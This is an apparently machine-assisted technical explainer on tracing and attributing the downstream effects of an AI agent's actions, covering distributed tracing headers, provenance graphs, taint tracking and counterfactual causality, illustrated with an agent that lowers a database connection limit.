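1. The harness sends the database the command that sets the limit to 40.
2. A deployment tool sends the order service its new version.
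3. The database sends the order service a refusal.

The database received message 1 before it sent message 3, so the limit change happened before the refusal, whatever the clocks show. The deployment also happened before the service received the refusal, because the service already had its new version by then. But the sending of message 1 and that of message 2 are concurrent, although they were three and a half hours apart, because no message led from one to the other and so neither could have influenced the other.

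Lamport reads a → b as meaning that a could have affected b, though it may not have. For example, the harness read the old limit from the database one second before changing it. By the same chain of messages, that read also happened before the refusal, but it didn't affect the refusal.

Programs can keep track of this order with counters. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message. The receiver sets its own counter higher than the number it received. If the harness sends the command at 5, the database might receive it at 6 and send the refusal at 7, and the order service would receive that at 8. Whenever a → b, a has the lower number. But an event can also have a lower number than one it is concurrent with. For example, the deployment tool might send its message at 2, although that event is concurrent with the harness sending its command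 at 5. To find out whether a chain connects two events, an investigator therefore needs a record of the messages.

### Traces, spans and the header that connects them

Distributed tracing keeps such a record for one request at a time. It works in five steps:

1. The first program to handle a request finds no trace identifier attached, so it generates a random one.
2. It records its own work as a span, a timed operation with an identifier of its own.
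3. When it calls another service, it sends along the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span.
4. The second service records a new span, names the first span as the parent, and does the same for any service it calls.
5. Every service sends its finished spans to a store, which uses the parents to assemble them into a tree.

All the services have to read the same header for this to work, including load balancers and managed services that a developer does not control. The Google Open Source Blog (2019) describes how Google and its partners designed a common header for this reason and took it to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) gives this example:

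`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Part | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `00` | Version | Version of the header format |
| `4bf9…4736` | Trace identifier | 32 characters, the same throughout the trace |
| `00f0…02b7` | Parent identifier | 16 characters for the caller's current span, new at each step |
| `01` | Flags | The caller may have recorded its part of the trace |

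A later draft, W3C's *Trace Context Level 3*, keeps version 00 and the same fields.

The header contains random numbers and no names, and W3C forbids putting personal information in it. Somebody who finds this trace identifier in a web service's log can't tell from it that run R-318 made the request, so the harness has to store the trace identifier in entry 0417 next to the run identifier. Kuehlewind and Birkholz think W3C's format could be a basis for auditing agents, but say it needs an extension for identity, delegation and the permissions in force.

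A matching trace identifier also doesn't prove origin, because any caller can put any value in the header. The W3C warns that attackers could forge identifiers that collide with real ones. Inside a company's own network, a match is good evidence, but a service open to the public needs a second check, such as the credentials on the request.

Recording every request is expensive, so many operators keep only a sample. If they keep one trace in a hundred at random, there is a 99% chance that they discard the trace of the limit change. W3C also describes tracing software that decides whether to keep a trace after seeing how long the request took or how it ended. In the example, such software might keep the traces of the failed orders and discard that of the limit change, which succeeded within a second. An operator who wants to attribute effects later should keep every trace in which an agent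 changed something.

### From the model call to the database write

Suppose the harness reaches `run_sql` through a separate tool server, which calls an internal web service that manages the company's databases. The trace of the limit change could then contain six spans. The identifiers here are shortened to two characters.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | None | Run R-318 | Harness |
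| b2 | a1 | Model call that returns the request for `run_sql` | Harness |
| c3 | a1 | Tool call with the value 40 | Harness |
| d4 | c3 | Tool server handles the call | Tool server |
| e5 | d4 | Web service handles the request | Web service |
| f6 | e5 | Database write | Web service |

The model had already returned its answer when the harness ran the tool, so the tool call is not a child of the model call. The harness has to log separately which answer contained the request. Databases generally don't read the header, so the web service records the database write. Some libraries add the trace identifier to the SQL command as a comment, so that the identifier also appears in the database's query log.

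An engineer who starts from the database write can follow the parents from f6 up to run R-318. This chain is strong evidence of which actor made the write, even though the account `ops_shared` is shared.

### The conventions in late 2026

Traces from different products are easier to search if the products name their spans the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats and software for tracing, publishes conventions for those names. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for a model call that generates a response or requests a tool call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover operations on agents.

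The conventions are still unstable. A history of them by the database company Greptime (2026) lists a tracing convention for tool servers in version 1.39 and a span for whole workflows in version 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Software that followed version 1.36 or earlier keeps its old behavior by default, so one company's traces may contain both names, and a search for only one would miss part of the record.

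In June 2026 the project moved these conventions to their own repository. As of August 21, the repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026).

Tracing across tool servers depends on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. The version dated July 28 documents how to put `traceparent` and two related keys into `_meta`, a metadata field in each request (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). An HTTP header would not be enough, because a tool server on the agent's own machine often uses standard input and output, which has no headers. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) called this version the latest in early September.

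The Model Context Protocol proposal behind this change mostly records what several implementations already did. It standardizes the spelling because even adding a prefix to `traceparent` would break traces. According to the Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate (2026), if every program supports tracing, a trace can appear as one tree that runs from the agent application through the tool server to whatever the server calls.

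Not every program carries the identifier to the next system. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added tracing to the protocol's Python kit in March 2026, but the kit records no spans until the user configures a tracing library. Strands Agents, a kit for building agents, has to patch private code in the older 1.x Python package to continue a trace on the server side, while the 2.x package continues the trace itself. According to *MCP Tracing*, in the documentation for the tracing product Langfuse, the agent and tool server produce separate traces by default. An operator can test whether the identifier carries over by making one harmless tool call and checking whether a single tree appears.

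The July version also removes an identifier that could help investigators. Under the previous version, a server could issue a session identifier that the client had to include in every later request, and an investigator could use it to group the server's log entries. Each request is now independent of the others. Clients should still include their name and version with each request, but these are the same for every run of the same software. Servers that need to keep information between calls can issue a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The action log records these handles with the other arguments, so they can connect calls from different traces.

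If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client has to retry the request with a new request identifier. The server may have carried out both requests, so a search for the second identifier would miss the first action. If the harness keeps both attempts in one trace, a search for the trace identifier finds both.

### Where the trace ends

Even a complete trace of the limit change does not include the failed orders, because the agent's trace ends when `SET PERSIST` writes the number 40 to a file. The file also records the time, the account and the host, but not a trace identifier.

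At 02:00 a scheduler starts the second agent's nightly job. The job receives no header, so its tracing software creates a new trace identifier, as W3C prescribes. Each customer's order starts another trace.

| Trace | First operation | Last operation that matters here |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | Run R-318 starts | Database saves the limit of 40 |
| Nightly job | Scheduler starts the job at 02:00 | Job opens 10 connections |
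| Failed order | Customer sends the order at 02:07 | Database refuses a connection |

These traces share no identifier. By Lamport's definition, the limit change happened before the refusal, because the same database handled both. Tracing doesn't record this link because it follows requests, and the three requests affected one another only through the database's limit and its count of open connections. If an agent searches for its own trace identifier and finds nothing after 14:02, it has learned only that its request ended then.

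The same break occurs whenever one program writes a file and another reads it later, because the second program receives the file's contents without the first program's trace. Recording the reads and writes can recover some of these links.

Queues delay work in a similar way. Suppose the order service puts confirmation emails in a queue, and a mail program collects them a hundred at a time. Each message can carry its own trace identifier, but the span for the batch can have only one parent. If the mail program uses the first message as the parent, the other 99 traces end at the queue.

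A cache can return an answer that another client's request produced. Under the new version of MCP, a server can mark some results as public, which allows shared intermediaries to store them and give them to other clients. If one agent's request puts a wrong value in the cache and a second agent receives it, the second agent's trace records that it received the value, but not whose request put it there.

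Third parties may drop or replace the header. W3C permits services to start a new trace for privacy reasons, though it asks vendors to keep restarts to a minimum. A payment provider outside the company will probably use its own identifiers. The harness can still save the request number the provider returns, so the two companies can compare records later.

The link between two systems is lost when a person copies text from one to the other. If an agent suggests a command in a chat and a person pastes it into a terminal, nothing in the terminal session links it to the chat. In Lamport's example of the same problem, someone makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who makes a second request on another. The system may put the second request first because the phone call happened outside it. One of his solutions is for the caller to give the friend the first request's timestamp,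 so that the friend can ask for a later one. An agent could similarly include its trace identifier in the suggested command, but the link then depends on the person copying the whole command.

### Partial repairs and their costs

In OpenTelemetry, a **span link** is a reference from one span to another, in the same trace or a different one. A span can have only one parent but many links, so the mail program could attach a hundred links to its batch. Links also suit scheduled jobs. If an agent creates a job that runs every night, and every run continues the agent's trace, that trace never ends. Each run can instead start a new trace and link it to the one in which the agent created the job.

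The later program can create a link only if it knows the earlier identifier, so somebody has to store that identifier in the queue message or the job's settings. The link is recorded on the later span, so an agent starting from its own earlier trace can find it only if the tracing store can search for links that point to that trace. If the operator deleted the earlier trace or never kept it, the link points to a trace that can't be retrieved.

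Span links would not have helped at 02:07, because the saved limit did not include an identifier for the order service to link to.

**Commit trailers** are labeled lines at the end of the message that describes a change in Git, the most common system for tracking versions of files. If the operator kept the connection limit in a Git repository, the agent's change could have this message:

```
Lower database connection limit from 100 to 40

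Agent-Run: R-318
Trace-Id: 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736
```

Git can show which commit last changed a given line, so an engineer who finds the number 40 can use the commit to identify the run. Commits usually last for years, far longer than most traces, so it helps to include the run identifier as well. The engineer can then look in the action log after the trace is gone.

The trailer is easy to add, but a developer can easily lose it, for example by combining several commits into one and rewriting the message. Anyone who can write a commit can type a false trailer, so the harness should add it and the repository should check it. The larger drawback is that the operator has to route every change through Git. The agent in the example changed the database directly, so no commit exists.

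**Labels on created resources** can carry the run identifier on things such as virtual machines and storage areas. An agent can then recognize months later that it created a machine, even if no trace survives. Label space is limited but usually sufficient. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services, a label value can have up to 63 characters, and a complete `traceparent` value needs 55.

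Labels can mislead when somebody copies a labeled resource, because the copy may keep the label of an agent that didn't make it. They also identify only the creator, not whoever made later changes. A setting such as `max_connections` has no place for a label.

A **change ticket** is an entry in a separate register that describes a change, its reason and who made it. It can cover a database setting, a deployment or a command pasted into a terminal. Writing tickets takes time, and people skip them for changes that seem minor. The harness could open one automatically for every change an agent makes, but an agent that changes hundreds of files an hour would soon fill the register with entries that nobody reads. The operator would have to decide which changes need a ticket, and might exclude one that later turns out to matter, such as lowering a connection limit from 100 to 40 at 14:02.

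If the harness had opened a ticket with the old value, the new value and the trace identifier, an engineer investigating at 02:07 could list the past day's changes to the orders database and the order service. The list would contain the limit change, and also the deployment of the new version if the person who deployed it had opened a ticket. It would not contain the nightly job, because the job ran as it did every night.

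## Following files, processes and data in a provenance graph

The trace of the limit change and the traces of the failed orders share no identifier, but they are connected by a database setting. The agent wrote the setting, and the database was still applying it twelve hours later. A provenance graph records such links. Its nodes include files, settings and running programs, and its edges show which program read or wrote what. An investigator can follow the edges from one request to another even if no header traveled between them.

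### The PROV model

Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define the vocabulary that the W3C recommends for such graphs. It has three kinds of node:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, an error message or the value of a setting.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Running a command is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. PROV's agents include people and organizations as well as software, so the person who deployed the new service version is one too.

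Four relations matter most for the connection-limit example.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to make use of an entity | The database's check of a new connection used the limit of 40 |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing a new entity | The limit of 40 wasGeneratedBy the 14:02 command |
| wasInformedBy | One activity used something that another generated | The check wasInformedBy the 14:02 command |
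| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The limit of 40 wasAttributedTo the first agent |

A provenance graph represents an object that changes as several entities. In Moreau and Missier's example, somebody drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, and "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge" can be separate entities. Likewise, the limit of 100 and the limit of 40 are two entities. A single node for the setting would link a connection that the database accepted at noon to a command that ran two hours later.

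Starting from the failure, the graph of the example looks like this:

```
error for the order, 02:07
└─ wasGeneratedBy: order service handles the order
   └─ used: refusal from the database
      └─ wasGeneratedBy: database checks the new connection
         ├─ used: limit of 40
         │  ├─ wasGeneratedBy: SET PERSIST command, 14:02
         │  └─ wasAttributedTo: first agent, run R-318
         └─ used: count of open connections
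            └─ wasGeneratedBy: database updates the count
               ├─ wasInformedBy: nightly job opens 10 connections
               └─ wasInformedBy: order service opens its connections
                  └─ used: new service version
                     └─ wasGeneratedBy: deployment, 17:30
```

The limit change, the deployment, the nightly job and the agent's run all appear. But the graph looks like this only if somebody recorded that the database compared the count with the limit. Databases don't normally log every such comparison, so an engineer who knows how the database works would probably have to add that edge.

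A path in the graph can also join things that had no influence on each other. For example, the order service may have read the customer's address while handling the failed order. The graph then links the address and the error message to the same activity, although the address had nothing to do with the error. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painting did not derive from that paint, even though the same activity used the paint and generated the painting. They conclude that one entity can derive from another only if a chain of usage and generation connects them, but that such a chain is not enough to establish derivation. PROV's users have to determine for themselves whether there was any influence.

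### Searching backward and forward

A backward query starts from an event and finds what could have led to it. The method goes back to BackTracker, a system from 2003 for investigating break-ins. BackTracker logs when a program on a Linux machine starts another program or reads or writes a file, then works through the log from the latest entry to the earliest. King, Mao and colleagues explain in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* that BackTracker adds an event to the graph if the event affected something already in the graph before that item's time threshold, which is the last moment at which an event could still matter.

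A short log for the example shows how this works.

| Time | Source | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 13:30 | Report program | Database |
| 14:02 | First agent's harness | Database |
| 16:00 | Backup program | Archive file |
| 17:30 | Deployment tool | Order service |
| 02:00 | Nightly job | Database |
| 02:07 | Database | Order service |
| 02:09 | Database | Engineer's terminal |

1. The search starts with the order service and a threshold of 02:07, when the order failed.
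2. The 02:09 event affected only the engineer's terminal, which is not in the graph, so the search skips it.
3. The 02:07 event affected the order service. The search adds the database, also with a threshold of 02:07.
4. The nightly job affected the database and the deployment tool affected the order service, so the search adds both.
5. The search skips the backup program, because nothing in the graph depends on the archive file.
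6. It adds the harness and the report program, because both affected the database before 02:07.

The result contains all three causes and one program that merely requested a sales report.

King and colleagues added the forward query, which finds what an event could have affected. It uses the same log but adds an event if an item in the graph affected it after that item's threshold. Starting from the harness's command at 14:02, the query adds the database, the order service and the engineer's terminal. To check whether it caused the failure, an agent can run both queries and keep the events that appear in both results, which here are the 14:02 command and the 02:07 refusal.

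King and colleagues also followed effects between machines by matching each network packet sent by one with the packet received by the other. They tested this by releasing a modified worm among four web servers, with ordinary web traffic in the background. The servers produced 1,628,937 events in 20 minutes. Starting from one suspicious program on one server, their system traced the worm back to the server it had entered first, and then forward to the other two.

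The same method can recover some links that distributed tracing loses. King and colleagues describe an intruder who logs in and schedules a slow network scan for that night. The scheduler starts the scan hours after the login, but the graph connects the two through the schedule file, which the intruder wrote and the scheduler read. The graph covers only machines that an administrator controls, so it would not include a payment provider's servers.

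### Building the graph while the agent works

An operating system's log contains no prompts or model responses. Agent frameworks often record these but store them separately from the records of other programs. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV so that one graph can hold both kinds of record.

In this provenance model, an AI agent is a type of PROV agent, while a tool execution and a call to a language model are both activities. The model call uses a prompt and generates a response, which the graph attributes to the agent. A wasInformedBy edge connects the tool execution to the model calls it relied on. The graph can also record the language model's name and settings, and the machine each task ran on.

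To collect the records, Souza and colleagues extended Flowcept, an open-source system that tracks scientific workflows. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code. Whenever the tool runs, Flowcept records its inputs and outputs and links them to the agent. A wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response.

That extra line on the `run_sql` tool would capture the command with the value 40 and the reply that it succeeded. It would not capture the database applying the limit at 02:07, because that happened outside the tool. Flowcept can also take in records from message queues, file systems and some databases, but the orders database would first have to record the refusal.

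Souza and colleagues tried their system on a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The printer builds a part layer by layer. For each layer, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the results of several control choices, and another program scores them. An agent tool then asks GPT-4o to pick one. Each decision is an input to the next, so one bad choice can affect the rest of the part.

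The demonstration included five queries. If the decision for layer 2 looks wrong, one query traces it back to the model call and retrieves the prompt and the response. Another traces a faulty decision back to its origin in the sensor data and forward to the results it affected.

Souza and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the printing process. They showed that the graph can answer such queries, but did not measure how often the answers identify the true cause. This gap matters because every decision feeds into the next. A print can have thousands of layers, and a forward query from layer 2 will return all the later ones, including those for which the model would have made the same choice anyway.

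### Rebuilding the graph from an ordinary log

Most existing action logs have no such edges. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs them afterwards from the list of tool calls and responses. The order of the list doesn't reliably show which calls depend on each other, because a call may reuse a result from many steps earlier and neighboring calls may be unrelated.

AgentTrails first collects the identifying strings in each tool response, such as filenames, web addresses and record numbers. If the arguments of a later call contain one of these strings, it adds an edge from the earlier result to the later call:

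eⱼ → aᵢ if K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(argsᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i

Here eⱼ is the result of step j, K(eⱼ) is the set of its identifying strings, and refs(argsᵢ) is the set of references in the arguments of call aᵢ. AgentTrails also stores weaker matches, such as shared values, search terms or column names, as candidates. A language model then proposes corrections to the draft graph. The software accepts a correction only if it refers to existing nodes, is consistent with the order of events and fits the graph's format. AgentTrails keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's edits distinguishable, so a reader can decide how much to trust each edge.

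An exact match on a long record number is good evidence of a dependency, because such a number rarely recurs by chance. A match on a short value is much weaker evidence, since the argument 40 in the limit command could match any earlier response containing a 40. The method can also miss real dependencies. If the first agent read that 25 connections were in use and chose 40 to leave some room, the two numbers wouldn't match, so that edge would have to come from the language model's guess.

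Wu and colleagues give no figure for how often AgentTrails gets the edges right, and they note that the field has no benchmark with known correct dependencies. They have labeled 234 edges in ten traces by hand and call the first results promising. Their demonstrations, a physics calculation and an analysis of gene data, also suit the method well, because the tools pass named datasets or computed quantities from step to step.

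### Dependency explosion

A provenance graph can become useless if it contains too many false edges. Suppose a database receives three requests and answers each one before reading the next. If each reply depends only on its own request, there are three true dependencies. But the operating system logs only that one process received and sent messages, so a graph that must include every possible dependency has to link each reply to all the requests received before it. The first reply gets one edge, the second two and the third three, for a total of six. For n requests, the total is n(n + 1)/2. With 1,000 requests, the graph has 500,500 edges, of which 1,000 are real dependencies.

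This growth is called dependency explosion. *ProTracer* (2016) attributes it to the assumption that every input to a process influenced all its later outputs. Making this assumption avoids missing any true causes, but makes them hard to find among the false ones.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a realistic case in which a user visits 11 websites and receives 14 emails within 29 minutes. One email contains a link to a malicious program. A backward query from that program leads to the browser, and from there to 225 network connections. Timing doesn't show which connection was malicious, because the one closest in time to the download was to Google, and the browser was active on 21 harmless connections after the malicious one and before it wrote the file.

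### Cutting the graph down

Lee and colleagues' remedy, BEEP, divides a long-running process into units of work. Long-running programs usually repeat a loop in which each round handles one request, email or mouse click. All 94 that they examined had this structure. BEEP finds the loops by observing test runs, then logs the start and end of each round. In the email case, this reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23 and led to the right email. The slowdown was below 1.4%.

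The graph still needs an edge between two units when one actually affects the other. In the browser, one unit loads a page and a different unit writes the file, so BEEP also logs when one unit reads data that another left in memory. An older method that split each process at every network read cut the graph to 145 edges but lost the path to the malicious email.

The connection-limit example needs these edges too, because the 14:02 command and the 02:07 refusal would be separate units of the database's work. If the log doesn't show that the second unit read the limit the first had written, the graph has no path from the refusal to the agent, and the agent would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do with the failure. The count of open connections, however, creates too many edges. Every program that has opened or closed a connection since the database started has changed the count, so each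 gets an edge to the refusal.

*MPI* argues that it is hard to make the test runs cover everything a program does, so it has developers annotate the program's high-level tasks instead. It reports cleaner graphs and lower overhead than BEEP and ProTracer. A harness could do something similar with little extra work, because it already tracks where each run and tool call begins and ends.

Taint tracking marks the data itself, starting from a chosen source. Whenever a program copies marked data or computes with it, the result is marked too. If the value 40 in the agent's command were marked, the stored setting would be too. But the error "too many connections" doesn't contain the number, because the limit determined only which branch of the program ran. A tracker that follows only copies and calculations will miss the limit's influence on the error. Marking everything a program does after it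 reads marked data will catch this influence, but soon almost everything is marked.

A third approach keeps the large graph and ranks what is in it. *NoDoze* (2019) scores each event by how often related events have happened before in the same company, then spreads the scores along the edges so that rare paths stand out. In a test on 364 security alerts, it consistently ranked the real alerts above the false ones and produced graphs about a hundred times smaller than those of traditional tools. The reported reduction in false alarms is 84% in one published version of the abstract and 86% in another.

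Ranking events by rarity would probably put the limit change near the top, because people seldom change that setting, and the nightly job near the bottom, because it runs every night, even though the failure depended equally on both. Fixed filters carry a similar risk. BackTracker's default rules leave out a Linux file that every login reads and writes, because that file makes each login appear to depend on all earlier ones. King and colleagues warn that any such filter may hide a step that mattered.

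### Why a language model makes it worse

A language model computes its output from everything in its context. If the context holds 60 tool results when the agent lowers the limit, any of them may have influenced the command, so a graph that includes every possible influence has to link all 60 to it. Splitting the run into steps doesn't solve this, because each step starts with the text of the earlier ones. Ordinary taint tracking also fails, because it would give every word the model writes the taint labels of everything in its context.

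The influence often isn't visible in the agent's command. The first agent's command would look the same whether it chose 40 because it saw 25 connections in use, because a guide it had read 30 steps earlier recommended low limits, or because of something in its training.

Wang and colleagues treat the inputs recorded for a step as an overestimate of what the step depended on. Asking the model which inputs mattered produces only a record of what it declares. The model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

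This uncertainty also limits what an agent can learn about its effects on other agents. Suppose the first agent had left a note in a shared file that the orders database had spare capacity, and the second agent had read it before scheduling its nightly job. The graph would show that the note entered the second agent's context, but not whether that agent would have scheduled the job without it.

### Narrowing down what shaped an output

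Information-flow labels are a coarse form of taint tracking that applies to whole messages. For example, if the harness labels a tool result "from the web", everything the model writes after reading it gets the same label. Wang and colleagues name Fides (2025) among the systems that track the spread of untrusted data this way.

Such labels are most useful for ruling out influences. If the agent lowered the limit before anything from the web had entered its context, no web page influenced that command during the run. Once a page has entered the context, every later call carries the label, whether or not the page affected it. A harness can delay this by storing the page outside the context and giving the model only a reference to it, but then the model can't work with the page's contents.

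*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a taint tracker designed for agents. It looks for flows from sources, such as an agent's stored memory, to actions with outside effects, such as sending an email, writing a file or pushing a code change. One family of 40 test scenarios covers implicit control flow, in which data affects what a program does without being copied into the result. The connection limit affected the failed orders this way.

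In one NeuroTaint evaluation, a language model judged whether the flows NeuroTaint had found were unsafe. A real flow counted as missed if NeuroTaint overlooked it or if the judge considered it safe. That scoring makes sense for blocking attacks, but it would be a poor measure for an agent that wants to know its own effects, because lowering a connection limit from 100 to 40 probably looked safe at 14:02. Wang and colleagues also advise readers to discount conclusions about information-flow tracking more than those about citing sources, because much of the work, including Fides and NeuroTaint, had not passed peer review.

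A more direct test is to remove one input and see whether the output changes. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRACER* while building a dataset of questions about images. A model answers each question using tools such as text recognition and a calculator, and each sentence of its answer cites the tool result that supports it. The researchers removed or masked each cited result, left everything else in place and evaluated the answer again. If neither the answer nor its citations changed, they discarded the record.

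Of 23,655 records, 14,183 (60%) passed the removal test and the other checks, which covered the format, the correctness of the answer and the plausibility of the citations. Because this share combines all the checks, it doesn't show how many citations failed the removal test. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can have several explanations. The model may have ignored the cited result, or found the same information elsewhere in the context. The test would therefore reject a result that the model did rely on if a second result contained the same fact.

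They then trained a small model to cite its sources as it answers. Rewarding it for citations that passed verification raised its citation accuracy from 77.53% to 93.61%. The verification checks whether the cited tool result exists and supports the sentence, but a citation can pass even if the model would have written the same sentence without that result.

All of this took place on recorded text, where removing a tool result is easy and harmless, but it is much harder to undo a limit change in a database that has since handled thousands of orders.

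### When a correct path leads to the wrong answer

Even in a complete graph, as Wang and colleagues point out for any log, neither order in time nor a recorded link shows that the outcome would have differed without the earlier event. A small change to the example shows how this can mislead an agent. Suppose that at 13:00 a person had already lowered the connection limit from 100 to 42, and the agent then lowered it to 40. At 02:07 the database compared its connections with the limit of 40, so the backward path leads to the agent's command, and every record along it is correct. But the service and the nightly job together tried to open 45 connections, so the database would have refused some of them even if the agent had left the limit at 42.

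## Testing whether the event would have happened without the action

The comparison with a limit of 42 applies what lawyers call the but-for test, which checks whether the event would have occurred but for the action. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) explains why the test is a good starting point and why it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

### Removing one action at a time

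In the original example, nobody had lowered the limit before the agent did, and the failure depended on all three actions:

| Action removed | Connections wanted | Limit | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 | Fail |
| E: limit change | 45 | 100 | Succeed |
| D: deployment | 35 | 40 | Succeed |
| J: nightly job | 35 | 40 | Succeed |

The test does not rank these causes. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) look for the step in a failed agent run whose correction would have saved the run, and by convention choose the earliest if several qualify. That convention would select the limit change here, but the deployment and the nightly job would still be causes.

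The answer also depends on how precisely the investigator describes the event. With a limit of 40, the database refuses 5 of the 45 connections, while with the earlier limit of 42 it would have refused 3. If each refusal makes one order fail, "some orders failed" would be true even without the agent's command, but the command caused two of the five failures. An agent that asks only whether there would have been an outage anyway will miss those two.

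### Two limits that would each have been enough

Suppose the second agent has also set a limit of 40 at a proxy, a program that stands between the database and the programs that use it. Call this action P. To keep the case simple, assume that the proxy and the database check each new connection at the same moment, and that either can refuse it. Write 1 for an action that happened and 0 for one that did not. The failure F then follows the rule

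F = D ∧ J ∧ (E ∨ P)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The orders fail if the deployment and the nightly job both happen and at least one of the two limits is in place.

Removing E now changes nothing, because the proxy still admits only 40 connections. Removing P changes nothing either, because the database also admits only 40. By the but-for test, neither agent caused the event, even though all 45 connections would have fit if neither had set a limit. This is overdetermination, in which two or more actions would each have been enough to cause the event.

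In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) developed a definition of causation that covers such cases. The definition describes a situation with equations like the one above, each giving the value of one variable in terms of others. An investigator can override one variable and work out what follows. Any action that passes the simple but-for test is a cause under every version of the definition, so D and J remain causes here, but the versions differ over E and P.

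The earlier version allows the investigator to set other actions aside before applying the but-for test:

1. Set P to 0, as if the second agent had never limited the proxy.
2. Remove E. The orders succeed.
3. Put E back, with P still at 0. The orders fail.

E therefore counts as a cause, and so does P by the same reasoning. The third step is one of the further checks that stop the investigator from finding a cause merely by inventing convenient circumstances. Those checks don't exclude every odd result. Halpern gives the example of an election in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate stands and gets no votes, the earlier version counts B's two voters as causes of A's victory, because one can imagine many of A's voters switching to the third candidate.

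Halpern's 2015 version is stricter. An action, or a set of actions, X is a cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the event both happened.
2. If the investigator changes X, while holding some other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had, the event does not happen.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

P actually happened, so the investigator may no longer set it to 0 when testing E. Removing E alone does not save the orders, so E by itself is not a cause. Removing both E and P does save them, and removing only one does not, so the pair is a joint cause and E is part of it. Halpern says that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense.

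Under either version, the first agent could accurately say that its limit was one of two, each of which was enough to make the orders fail. The errors will therefore stop only when an engineer raises or removes both limits. An engineer who raises only the database's limit will see the errors continue, and may conclude that the first agent had nothing to do with them. If the engineer then restores that limit and removes only the proxy's, the errors will still continue, and the second agent will seem uninvolved too.

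The result also depends on what counts as the agent's own action. If one operator runs both agents, everything the agents did, taken together, passes the simple but-for test for the failure, even though no single action passes it. How much responsibility each agent should bear is a separate question.

Halpern and Pearl stress that a causal claim holds only relative to a chosen model, and that the answer can differ between two closely related models. For example, the model of the two limits could include three more variables for how the failure came about: only the database refused, only the proxy refused, or both did. In fact both did. The test can hold the first two variables at their actual value, "no", and remove E. The database then stops refusing, so all three variables are "no" and the orders succeed in the model. This makes E a cause by itself, even under the 2015 definition. Halpern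 defends this result, arguing that people who put the mechanism into a model care which mechanism operated. An agent that reports being a cause should therefore say which actions and mechanisms it took into account.

### One limit acts before the other

In a more realistic arrangement, each connection first reaches the proxy, which passes it to the database only if it is within the proxy's limit. At 02:07 the proxy refuses five connections, so the database never receives them. This is called pre-emption, where one sufficient action causes the event before the other can.

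In Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people say that Suzy broke the bottle, yet the but-for test doesn't count her throw as a cause, because the bottle would have broken without it. The test gives the same wrong result for the proxy, because without the proxy's limit the database would have refused the connections.

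The 2015 definition gives the intuitive answer if the model includes what each component did. The database actually refused nothing. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes P, the second agent's limit, the orders succeed, so P is a cause. E, the first agent's limit, is neither a cause nor part of one, because the proxy still refuses the connections when E is removed, whatever the investigator holds fixed at its actual value.

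An agent can use the logs to distinguish these two cases, which the but-for test treats alike. If the proxy and the database checked connections simultaneously, both would have logged refusals at 02:07, whereas only the proxy would have logged them if it checked first. Even if the proxy checked first, the first agent still has a reason to raise its limit, because the database will start refusing connections as soon as somebody removes the proxy's limit.

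### Changes that happen anyway

Each of these tests needs a baseline, a description of what would have happened, or how often, without the agent's action. The state of the system just before the action can be a poor baseline, even though it is already in the log, because conditions can later change for other reasons. The database had 25 connections in use at 14:02 and programs needed 45 at 02:07, but the agent did not cause that increase.

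Other people's plans also belong in the baseline. Suppose a maintenance script was due to set the limit to 40 at midnight but skipped the step because the limit was already 40. Without the agent, the script would have set the same limit two hours before the failure. An investigator who compares that night with one in which the limit stayed at 100 will wrongly conclude that the failure depended on the 14:02 command.

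Biologists have studied a version of this problem in animals, which have to distinguish changes they produce from changes in their surroundings. AI safety researchers encountered the problem when they tried to train agents to avoid side effects.

### Comparing a prediction with what happens

When a person's eyes move, the image on the retina shifts, but the room seems to stay still. The image alone does not show whether the eyes or the room moved. In 1950, von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed an explanation that they called the reafference principle (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020, *A History of Corollary Discharge*). Reafference is the sensory input that an animal's own movement produces. According to the principle, the nervous system keeps a copy of each movement command, uses it to predict the resulting input and subtracts that prediction from the actual input. The animal treats the remainder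 as a sign of outside events, according to *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*.

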